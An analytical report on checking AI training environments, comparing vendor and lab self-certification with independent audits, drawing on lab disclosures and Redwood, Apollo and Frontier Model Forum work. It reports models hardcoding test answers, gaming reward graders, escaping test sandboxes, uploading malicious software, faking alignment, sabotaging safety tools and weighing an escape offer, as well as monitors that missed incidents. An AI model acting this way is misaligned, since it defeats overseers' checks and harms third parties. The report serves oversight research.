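# Independent verification of AI training environments and evaluations, compared with self-certification by vendors and labs

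## What is being checked, and who checks it now

Companies that build advanced AI models (labs) train and test them on tasks that software scores. They write some of these tasks themselves and buy others from outside vendors. Verification means checking that the scoring is right, that the task is possible, and that purchased tasks match the seller's description. At present, the vendor that sells a task or the lab that uses it does most of this checking, so the industry largely certifies itself. Independent verification would give some of the work to a person or organisation that neither sells the task nor profits when it passes. Whether that would help depends largely on what can go wrong in a task.

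### Learning from scored tasks

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Labs began with mathematics and programming, where software can check answers easily, and have since moved into office work such as spreadsheets and customer databases. Barber and Denain, in an interview study of the trade published in the research institute Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, describe the environment as the set of actions open to the model, plus everything that determines what those actions do, such as files, a running program or a simulated website. A task is an instruction together with a grader, which may be a program or a second model with a marking scheme. The full record of one attempt is called a rollout.

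This invented example has the usual form of a coding task. A letting agency's program charges rent by the day, but a bug makes its function for counting the days between two dates ignore leap years, so a tenancy that runs across 29 February is counted one day short. The environment contains the program's code repository and the tools to edit and run it. The instruction repeats a customer's complaint. The grader is a set of hidden tests that check for 29 days from 1 February to 1 March in 2024, 28 days between the same dates in 2023, and 366 days from 1 January 2020 to 1 January 2021. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

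Tasks like this come from real bug fixes. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the makers of SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, produce them in bulk. They start from about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, keep those that come with tests, and have a language model write the installation instructions. Then they run the tests. A task counts as valid if at least one test fails on the old code and the engineers' own fix makes all the failing tests pass without breaking anything that worked before. About 21,000 tasks remain, fewer than one in twenty of the proposed changes. Vendors also buy private repositories from companies for the bugs and fixes in their history, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

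Suppose a model "fixes" the rent program by treating every fourth year as a leap year. All three tests pass, but the program will still get February 2100 wrong, since 2100 is not a leap year and no test covers a date that late. This is a false pass that involves no cheating. A model could also cheat if someone has left the repository's later history on the disk. It could find the tests there and write a function that returns 29, 28 and 366 for the tested dates and keeps the old arithmetic for all others. Auriel W, who worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, lists this kind of hardcoding among the faults she looks for in environments. It is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader or the environment without doing the task. The training algorithm can't distinguish the partial fix, the hack and a correct fix, because each scores 1.

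The opposite error is a false fail. Suppose the engineers who originally repaired the program added a helper function named `is_leap`, and a fourth hidden test calls that function by name, though the instruction never mentions it. A model that replaces the faulty code with the programming language's own date routines scores 0, even though its solution is correct for every year.

A broken environment can have the same effect even when the grader is sound. Auriel W describes a sales agent using a simulated customer database that, under load, returns data that is minutes old. The agent acts sensibly on what it sees, but the grader marks it down, and over many attempts the model learns to avoid the correct procedure.

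### Why a small error rate matters in training

Suppose that 2% of attempts at the rent task truly repair the program and another 1% are false passes. Out of 1,000 attempts the grader rewards 30, and 10 of those teach the wrong thing. That is a third of all rewarded attempts, from a grader that judged 990 attempts out of 1,000 correctly. More generally, if a share *p* of attempts solve the task and a share *f* are false passes, the wrong part of the reward is *f* / (*p* + *f*). With *f* at 1% throughout:

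| Attempts that truly solve the task | Share of rewarded attempts that are false passes |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 56% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 70% | 1.4% |

The upper rows are realistic. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts (one in 128 is 0.8%). One described discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, because the model has little left to learn from it. A given rate of false passes therefore does the most damage on hard tasks, which are the ones labs most want.

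Training algorithms such as GRPO, a common choice for language models, compare attempts at the same task. The simplest version subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 3% of attempts are rewarded, the average is 0.03, so a rewarded attempt counts for +0.97 and an unrewarded one for −0.03. A hardcoded answer that passes is therefore reinforced as strongly as a real repair. A false fail mostly wastes a good attempt, which counts for −0.03 instead of a large positive value. This is the milder error, at least when it happens at random. If the grader rejects the date-routine solution every time, the model will learn to avoid a good method.

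*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent theory as predicting that a noisy grader slows learning without changing where it ends, so enough extra computing would make up for the errors. This seems plausible for random errors, because no particular behaviour can reliably collect the undeserved rewards. The prediction is much less reassuring about a trick that works every time. Hardcoding takes no understanding of calendars, and if it is easier for the model to repeat than the repair, the share of rewards given wrongly can climb well above the third it started from.

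### What a verifier could certify

The most basic claim is that a high score means the model did the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees put this first and named reward hacking as their main worry about quality, though they thought models had become less prone to it over the previous year. The automatic validity test that Kourabi and Patel describe confirms only that the old code fails and that one known repair passes. It doesn't check whether wrong repairs fail or other correct ones pass, so the rent task would pass the test with both the every-fourth-year rule and the hardcoded answers undetected. To catch those, someone has to write bad solutions on purpose or read the high-scoring rollouts to see how the model got its score. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

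A task must also be solvable. When every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, and the score of zero could mean that the task is either hard or broken. The usual check is a blind solve, in which a person who has not seen the answer attempts the task from the instruction alone. The test that calls `is_leap` shows why the person must not have seen the answer. The engineers' own fix passes that test, so the task technically has a solution, but nobody working from the complaint would think to write a function with that name.

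A verifier could also certify that the answers have not leaked. Answers can leak inside the environment, as with the repository history in the rent example. Interviewees mentioned models that looked up later versions of the code and models that searched for a published solution. A model may also have trained on the answer before anyone tested it, and that leak can be found only by checking the lab's training data, not by inspecting the task. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the data companies that supply Chinese and American labs, relays unconfirmed reports of buyers acquiring test questions to climb leaderboards.

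Verification also covers the environment's isolation from outside systems. The rent task needs only files, but a task in web browsing or computer security may need a network, and a model that gets from the simulated network to the real one acts on real systems. Unlike the other faults, a failure of isolation may harm third parties rather than the vendor or the lab. Such breaches have happened during tests.

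The last thing to check is whether the vendor has described the tasks accurately. A vendor may say that practising doctors wrote them, or that no other lab has bought them, and the files themselves will seldom prove it. 虎嗅网 mentions reports, again unconfirmed, of experts who lent their names to data that a model had generated. A researcher at one of the newer, smaller labs told Barber and Denain that, when managing contractors paid for their expertise, a lab has trouble telling whether they simply asked a language model. Outside checks have produced some measurements of how often real tasks fail on these points.

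### One item, several uses

A lab can use the rent task and its grader for training, by feeding the scores back into the model, or for evaluation, by reporting the scores. Labs also collect the successful rollouts and train the model to imitate them. One vendor employee in Barber and Denain's study estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Vendors often do not know how a lab uses a task after delivery.

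The same defect has a different effect in each use. In an evaluation, the 1% of false passes would raise a true score of 2% to a reported 3%, and a true 70% to 71%. In imitation training, a third of the examples would be bad, with no failed attempts to counteract them. A task that has been used for training is also no longer a reliable measure, because the model may score well only by remembering it, so labs and outside evaluators set some tasks aside as a held-out set.

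Some vendors both test models and sell environments for training them. Halluminate, a nine-person company in San Francisco, released a benchmark in August 2026 that put seven leading models through 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition; the best average score was 51%. Shao (2026) reports in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that the company's business is to find where models fail at financial work and build training environments aimed at those gaps. In *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, Dina (2026) describes another vendor whose environments are used for both training and testing.

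### The supply chain

Much of what outsiders know about this market comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, newer labs and the leading labs, nine in calls and nine in writing. All 18 are on the selling or buying side, most are unnamed, and the prices they gave are from memory and unaudited. But they were surprisingly frank about bad products for people with something to sell. One lab researcher complained of a "large amount of useless bad environments", mostly careless copies of websites.

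Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 start-ups that specialise in environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. One founder says their advantage is that they can staff a large project quickly. Software companies sometimes help to build tasks around their own products. The labs also have their own teams, and one founder has recently seen "substantially more in-housing", which saves the labs the vendor's margin and keeps their training plans confidential.

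Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced tasks at $200 to $2,000, and rare and complex software tasks at $20,000. Copies of simple websites cost around $20,000, and a faithful replica of a product like Slack perhaps $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the vendor Mechanize, estimate this compute at about $2,400 per task. They use the comparison to argue for fewer and better tasks, which is what Mechanize sells. The estimate is sensitive to the cost of each attempt. At $7.50 each, 320 attempts cost $2,400, but at $1 each they cost $320. In both cases, a lab that trains on a defective task loses more in compute than the lowest purchase prices for a task.

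A lab that wants a task to itself pays roughly four to five times the ordinary price. Without exclusivity, the vendor can sell the same task again at almost no extra cost. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch, reported in August 2026 that the vendor Micro1's gross margins on such ready-made data reach 80–90%. Forbes' *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* traced sales of this kind by American vendors to Chinese labs. It cites industry sources who estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, only part of it on RL environments.

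When a vendor resells a product, any defect it missed reaches every buyer. Buyers also have no certificate to rely on, so they look at what other buyers chose. ChinaTalk writes that Chinese labs reportedly buy exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI use, because they assume those are the good ones.

Newer figures point to rapid growth, though not to a reliable total.

- Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) records. Its revenue covers expert labour and data of every kind, so it is only a ceiling on what Mercor earns from environments.
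- Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that the company's annualised revenue had passed the mid-eight figures and that four of the top five American labs with closed models were paying customers. Scale AI, an older data company, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.
- For Anthropic, thought to be among the largest buyers, the estimates are far apart. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, whereas Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put its spending with coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions a year, with three- to fivefold growth likely into 2026.

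Even the $1 billion would be small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### First, second and third parties

People who certify ordinary products classify checks by who does them. The maker does a first-party check, the customer does a second-party check, and a body that neither sells the product nor profits from its passing does a third-party check. A vendor does a first-party check when it runs the rent program's tests against the old code and the repaired code. The lab does a second-party check if it then reads a sample of rollouts, notices the hardcoded dates and sends the task back.

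Vendors and labs both check environments now, with uneven thoroughness. The larger vendors include quality control in their price. Among buyers, Auriel W, who reports reading thousands of rollouts over five years, advises teams to fix the environment first if it causes more than 5% of attempts to fail. 虎嗅网 reports that labs have also begun removing a supplier's data from training to measure its effect, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be poor. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies and, Kourabi and Patel believe, makes vendors in most fields use set technical frameworks. At Google, individual research teams do the buying. Barber and Denain mention no third party that does this checking. An outside checker would struggle to get access because most vendors keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. Prime Intellect,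 which runs an open hub for environments, is an exception.

Second-party checking gives the lab a strong reason to be careful, because its own money and model are at stake. But the lab is not always fully separate from the vendor. Halluminate's chief executive says individual researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in the company, and insiders from the same three companies back Bespoke Labs. Neither report suggests that these people choose what their employers buy. The move to in-house production reduces the separation more. A lab that builds its own tasks is both maker and customer, so even its strictest inspection of them is first-party checking.

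The same shift happens whenever a lab uses a bought task to make a claim of its own. The lab is an independent customer when it checks the vendor's work, but it becomes the seller when it tells users, investors and governments that its model passed the test, and its check on the vendor is then a check on its own claim. In the rent example, a lab that publishes the score gains by finding the test that wrongly requires `is_leap`, because its model's score goes up, but gains nothing by finding the hardcoded dates.

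## The case for letting labs and vendors certify their own work

A lab that trains on a broken task is the first to lose money on it. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each and one in ten is broken. If training on a task takes about $2,400 of compute, as the founders of Mechanize estimate, the thousand broken ones waste $3.4 million, most of it on compute. The model may also turn out worse, and labs make their money from models. So the lab has a reason to look for broken tasks, and it has better evidence than anyone else for finding them.

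### What the lab stands to lose and what it can see

Training on flawed environments can damage a model's behavior well beyond the tasks in those environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that its monitors or reviewers had marked as open to reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. A company that wants to sell models for programming and office work therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep such environments out of training.

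The lab also sees far more attempts than anyone else because it runs dozens or hundreds of rollouts on each task, often with a model that nobody outside has used. A verifier could run the rent task on a public model, but the lab's newest model is more likely to find a trick that earlier models missed. Interpreting a rollout also requires knowing how the lab trains. If the lab filters out hardcoded answers before they reach the training algorithm, an outsider who saw only the rollout and its score would report a defect that doesn't harm the model.

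Labs can act quickly too. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers and caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and restarted from an earlier saved copy. An outside verifier who reported every few months would have caught these problems far too late.

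Finally, a lab that checks its own work does not have to show its secrets to anyone. A competitor that saw which environments the lab buys would learn what the lab's next model is meant to do well. Confidentiality is already one of the reasons Barber and Denain heard for building environments in-house.

### Meinke's concession and Park's reply

Some advocates of more outside scrutiny accept part of this case. In July 2026 Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that third parties should examine how labs train their models, including the RL environments. But he is sceptical of selling this to labs as a way to catch broken graders early and save money. He thinks labs already want to find reward hacking that gets in the way of training, and that they have "a large comparative advantage over any external party" on such problems because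 they are better at debugging and know their own systems. Apollo hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so this concession goes against its own interest.

Meinke wants outsiders to look for problems that the lab has less reason to look for itself. His main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. A scheming model might work well for customers, so no product team would have a reason to investigate. His impression is that the teams who work on model behaviour before a release are already rushed and short of resources.

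The same distinction applies to ordinary defects in tasks. In a training task, the lab will want to find both the hidden test that calls `is_leap` and the hardcoded dates, since either one makes the model worse. But it may have little reason to look for an error that doesn't affect the scores, the training run or the customers, even if no one else could find it.

Jongwon Park, who was writing a longer piece in favour of third-party audits of RL environments, agreed with nearly all of Meinke's argument but not the concession. He expects that labs still miss many ways to hack their graders, because the members of an internal team share blind spots that they can't remove by searching harder. Companies with strong security teams still hire outsiders to try to break into their systems, and pay strangers who report bugs. Park grants that security and AI development are very different, but suspects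 that labs would benefit from outside audits even on defects they already want to find.

Park's argument is a reasonable one for a lab to hire outsiders, but not yet one for requiring it to. Companies mostly buy penetration tests for their own benefit and receive the results themselves, so a lab could accept everything Park says and go on certifying its own work. Penetration testers also have settled rules about whom to tell of a vulnerability and when, as the security researcher Carlini, a former penetration tester, explains in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. With AI models, he simply writes a paper and posts it. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) likewise describes the reporting of flaws in AI systems as far behind that in software security. The lack of settled rules matters less for an environment that only one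 lab uses, since that lab is the obvious party to tell. If a vendor has sold the same task to four labs, it is less clear who should hear about a defect, and in what order.

A company hires penetration testers because it can't watch its real attackers practise, whereas in an RL environment the model being trained acts as the attacker. It tries thousands of approaches, and the algorithm strengthens whatever scores well, so the lab is unlikely to be short of attempted exploits. It is harder for the lab to notice that a high score came from a trick. Park's point about blind spots is strongest here, because the people who wrote the grader may also decide what counts as cheating. The labs' own disclosures give some idea of how well they detect these tricks.

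### What the labs' own checks caught and missed

Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking only late in training, and with that model it began building tools to watch for bad habits learned in RL. The tools became an automated review of every environment, before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one it flagged. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, made every environment conform to an agreed specification, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. Over 10% of the environments in its production mix had problems, ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration.

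The 10% figure can support either side. Anthropic stopped a valuable activity for a month and repaired its environments without a regulator telling it to, as supporters of self-certification would expect. But those environments were already in use, at a company with money, skill and a strong motive to get them right. The figure is also Anthropic's own count, and it covers environments, not attempts or rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the training was affected.

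Anthropic also admits that in some cases its automated monitors correctly flagged an environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm and the flawed environment stayed in training. More rollouts or better tools would not have helped, because the monitors had already caught the problem. A second reviewer might have helped, but that reviewer could have come from another team at Anthropic just as well as from outside. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

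It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks in the summer, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. By 31 August most RL had resumed, with a new automated monitor in the high-risk environments. Some environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand, and others until an improved monitor was ready.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a more formal procedure, in which a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. The proposal is based on the safety cases that aviation and nuclear power companies use to justify running something dangerous, which are reasoned arguments backed by evidence. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation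 and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines, says that AI agents are to find and repair faulty RL environments, alongside automated and human review of the training data. A run is to stop automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

The guidelines also try to address the company's blind spots. A colleague who did not write the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. Under the guidelines, auditors should also have enough access to check the argument. At that point, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. By November, as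 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

These are serious controls, but they remain first-party checks because OpenAI's own staff and board operate them. A veto can keep people from ignoring a known defect, but someone has to notice the defect first.

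### When graders saw the model's private reasoning

One such defect, which affected both companies, exposed the model's chain of thought to graders. The chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and labs read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If the grader sees it too, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the lab loses some of its warning signs, so labs try to hide it from graders. The mistake is easy to overlook because training carries on normally and the scores look fine.

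About 8% of Anthropic's training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the reasoning in this way, and the same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that Anthropic had already caught a separate, much smaller exposure in Opus 4.6. Redwood thinks someone could have caught the larger error with little effort by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the grader received, knowing that reasoning should not be there.

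Reading 100 random samples would almost certainly have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples contain the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller exposure affected less than 0.01% of samples, so reading 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 30,000. For errors that rare, Redwood Research suggests a test that a computer can run in bulk, which changes only the reasoning in each attempt and checks whether the score changes.

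Redwood Research guesses that noticing the error would have taken someone a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It admits that its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic is speculation, and notes that Anthropic's risk reports did not rely much on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority. This fits Meinke's argument well, because Anthropic had all the access and skill it needed to find the error but less reason to look for it.

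OpenAI found its own case by building a system to detect this kind of error and running it over past training. It showed outsiders a draft of its findings before publishing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI thought serious harm was unlikely because seeing the reasoning had made no measurable difference to the grader's scores, and a test of how easily monitors could read the model's intentions gave about the same results throughout the affected training.

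Redwood mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. But the evidence could not rule out a case in which the model mentions a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only in those. That would be about 15 in every million attempts (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake), too few for OpenAI's tests to detect. In a very large training run, it might still be enough to teach the model not to mention such things.

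Whether it would be enough depends partly on how much RL OpenAI does, which is a commercial secret. OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but Redwood still judged that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people. OpenAI found the error and ran the experiments, and Redwood improved the account, but a sceptic still has to take part of it on trust.

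Something similar happened in July, when Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for cases where Claude might have reached the real internet, and disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling files for METR, a research organisation it had asked to investigate independently, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to a second stage of review, and found nothing else as serious. Few outsiders could have run a search on that scale, though preparing for an outside investigation led Anthropic to discover the gap in its first search.

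Outside partners can introduce faults as well. One partner had built all the evaluations in which these four incidents occurred, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic now asks partners to check the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model given an impossible task often tries to get around it. Anthropic's own monitors can also miss incidents. New monitors it tried, which read the model's reasoning, missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation.

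### What vendors can promise

The vendors' case rests mainly on repeat business. Most specialist start-ups have only one to three customers, so losing one unhappy lab can cut a company's revenue by a third or more. Quality standards also limit how fast they can grow. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard was holding back the company's revenue. That limit would not exist if labs bought tasks regardless of quality. Another founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.

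Vendors and buyers both test tasks before training. They use blind solves for tasks that no model can pass, and buyers set a minimum pass rate, such as one success in 128 attempts. The minimum is a sensible acceptance test, but a false pass can satisfy it. If the grader for an impossible task wrongly accepts 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one apparent success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.99^128, or 72%. The task will usually look hard but solvable, which is what the lab wants to buy. A blind solve would expose the flaw, but a vendor that sees a few successes has no obvious reason to pay for one.

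Some vendors openly discuss weak graders. Invisible Technologies warns that a reward function often only approximates a correct result and that models will inevitably exploit the gap. The warning is also marketing, so it shows how vendors compete for business but is not evidence of how often their graders fail.

In Auriel W's experience, vendors often deliver broken software, which the lab may have to throw away after it has spoiled a training run. One faulty environment rewards a customer-support agent for marking a ticket as resolved, even if the customer still has the problem. Another returns a default value when a request takes too long, so the model learns that some actions always succeed. In others, files left over from one attempt affect the score of the next, or the model can press a button that doesn't exist in the real product.

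A careful demonstration could still miss several of these faults. A vendor that runs each task once on a lightly loaded machine won't see the timeouts or the leftover files. Auriel W therefore wants environments to handle the same load as the real service, so the copy of a service that handles 200 requests a second should handle 200 as well. Her evidence is personal experience, mostly from the buyer's side, and she gives no failure rates by vendor.

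Such faults may get through partly because some vendors discourage workers from reporting them. @SkyeSharkie, a pseudonymous X user who claims to have been laid off by a company that made computer-use environments, wrote that workers could mark an environment as broken, but that the company strongly discouraged this because it reduced the volume of data, and that workers were supposed to build tasks around the broken parts instead. Nobody has confirmed this, and it concerns one unnamed company, but it is plausible at a vendor paid by the task.

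Even a careful vendor usually can't see what happens after delivery. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the environments for RL versus producing examples to imitate, the founder thought the question "would be pretty hard to answer". How customers use the environments affects what the vendor should check, because imitation training has no failed attempts to offset a false pass. The vendor is also unlikely to have tested the task on the lab's next model. The vendor can certify the task as it was on the day of sale, but someone with access to the later rollouts has to check it again.

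### When buyers cannot see quality

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in a 1970 paper on the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who stop selling. The average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and the market can shrink to only lemons or disappear.

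Some invented figures show how this could work for tasks. A careful vendor spends $1,500 on a task worth $2,000 to the lab after training costs, while a careless vendor spends $300 on a worthless one. If the lab can't tell them apart and a share *q* of the tasks is sound, it will pay at most $2,000 × *q*. At 80% sound, that is $1,600, so the careful vendor makes $100 a task and the careless one makes $1,300. Below 75%, the price no longer covers the careful vendor's costs. If the lab also wastes $2,400 of compute on each bad task, it will pay at most $2,000 × *q* − $2,400 × (1 − *q*), and careful vendors can cover their costs only if at least about 89% of tasks are sound.

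Inspection can save the market by making careful work more profitable than careless work. If the lab pays $1,800 for each task that passes its checks, and all sound tasks pass, a vendor earns more by being careful once the checks reject more than two-thirds of bad tasks. Repeat business also helps, but slowly. A vendor that is paid before the defects come out saves $1,200 a task by being careless, then loses the customer and gives up $300 a task in every later quarter. It ends up worse off only if it could have expected more than four further quarters of business. The higher the profit on future sales, the fewer quarters it takes.

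The real market only partly resembles a market for lemons. Labs pay from $200 to $20,000 for a task, and they would be unlikely to pay the higher price if they could see no difference. But the market does have some of the symptoms. Buyers complain of useless environments, Chinese labs reportedly copy the purchases of American ones, and labs are making more of their own tasks, as buyers do when they don't trust the sellers.

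The owner of a bad car soon finds out, but a lab that mixes thousands of tasks in one training run may never learn that a grader accepted wrong answers. A vendor's reputation can suffer only for defects that are discovered, and exclusive contracts and secrecy make it less likely that other customers will hear about the defects one lab finds. Reputation should therefore work well against crashes and impossible tasks, but poorly against false passes, because they look like success.

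Independent certification is a common remedy when buyers can't judge quality themselves, but it helps only if the certifier can see something the buyer can't. A certificate on a purchased task may therefore add little for a large lab that reads its own rollouts, but a smaller lab without a team to read them would gain more.

### The Frontier Model Forum's middle position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, favors using third-party assessments where they are useful, to complement a lab's internal safety work but not to replace it. An outsider can confirm the lab's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, or challenge it with different methods, including deliberate attacks. An outsider can also supply expertise or staff that the lab lacks.

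The Forum has in mind tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than everyday checks of training tasks, but the same division would work for the rent program. An outsider would confirm the lab's work by rerunning the hidden tests on the old and the repaired code, and challenge it by submitting the every-fourth-year rule to see whether the grader accepts it. An expert in tenancy contracts could supplement it by saying whether the agency should count both the first and the last day, a question a software team might never think to ask.

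The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, acknowledges in its report that outsiders can find problems, since repeating a test often reveals errors in the original, such as a biased scoring method or a result that depends on small changes in wording. But the labs would decide when to bring in an outsider and how deep the assessment goes, and a lab that doesn't suspect a problem has little reason to ask for help.

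The Frontier Model Forum also warns that documents show how a lab meant its system to work, which may differ from how it actually works. Anthropic, for example, worked hard to avoid training on the chain of thought, but the reasoning was still exposed to its grader. A reviewer could have approved the company's plans and missed the error, but would almost certainly have found it by reading 100 of the grader's actual inputs.

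## The case for verifiers independent of both vendor and lab

There are five arguments for outside verifiers, and they do not all apply to the same companies or the same defects. First, vendors and labs may not look for defects that do not hurt them. Second, a badly trained model can harm people who never bought or sold the task. Third, a lab cannot prove a claim that rests on secret data. Fourth, an outsider can learn from several labs at once. Fifth, an outsider may notice what the people who built a task overlook.

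### Defects that cost their maker nothing

Once a lab has paid for a task, a defect hurts the vendor only if somebody finds it, so the vendor has little reason to search for defects that the lab's acceptance test will miss. The lab has more reason to search when it trains on the task, but not when it publishes a score that the defect has raised, as with the hardcoded dates in the rent example. The incentive argument for independent verification therefore applies to vendors generally, but to labs only for some defects.

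Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) adds a non-financial reason. People who audit their own company may go easy on it because they don't want to slow their colleagues down, even if everyone involved means well. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about environments, though they may have done so by mistake rather than out of leniency.

Harm to outsiders makes the problem worse. Suppose that a careful review of a batch of environments costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding, in time, a serious defect that the usual checks missed. If the defect would cost the lab $200,000, the review is worth $20,000 to the lab on average, so the lab skips it. If the defect would also do $1 million of damage to other companies, the review is worth $120,000 to everyone combined. More generally, a lab that counts only its own losses will skip a worthwhile review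 whenever the price lies between *d* × *L* and *d* × (*L* + *E*), where *d* is the chance of finding the defect, *L* is the lab's loss and *E* is the loss to everyone else.

Below that range the lab pays for the review anyway, so these two arguments support outside checks only for defects that the lab does not already pay for. They also do not show that outside checks are the only remedy, because a lab that had to compensate everyone its model harmed would want the $50,000 review for its own sake. But liability works poorly when nobody can trace the harm to a training task, or when the damage is more than the company can pay. Tracing harm to a vendor would be harder still, since the vendor rarely sees how its tasks affected the model.

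### How learned cheating can spread

The size of *E* depends partly on whether a model that learns to cheat on tasks also behaves badly elsewhere. The best-known evidence that it can is a November 2025 Anthropic study by 21 researchers, some of them from Redwood Research. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that its scores on every test of misalignment rose sharply when it learned to cheat.

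The model showed behaviours nobody had trained it to show, including pretending to be aligned, sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. Researchers call this kind of spread from a narrow lesson to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". When the experimenters asked the model to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

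CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* describes a test in which the model was working as a customer service agent when hackers sent it a hidden offer to free it in exchange for secret access. The model declined, but its reasoning showed that it had considered the chance to lose its safety constraints and decided that the risk of getting caught was too high. An evaluator who saw only the refusal would have marked it as good behaviour.

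Ordinary safety training helped only partly, as the model behaved well in chat but not in programming. Telling the model during training that it was allowed to cheat worked much better. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell sharply, whereas strict warnings against cheating increased that misbehaviour. The researchers theorise that a model with permission to cheat does not connect cheating with deception and sabotage. Anthropic says it now trains Claude this way, as a backstop in case it fails to detect cheating.

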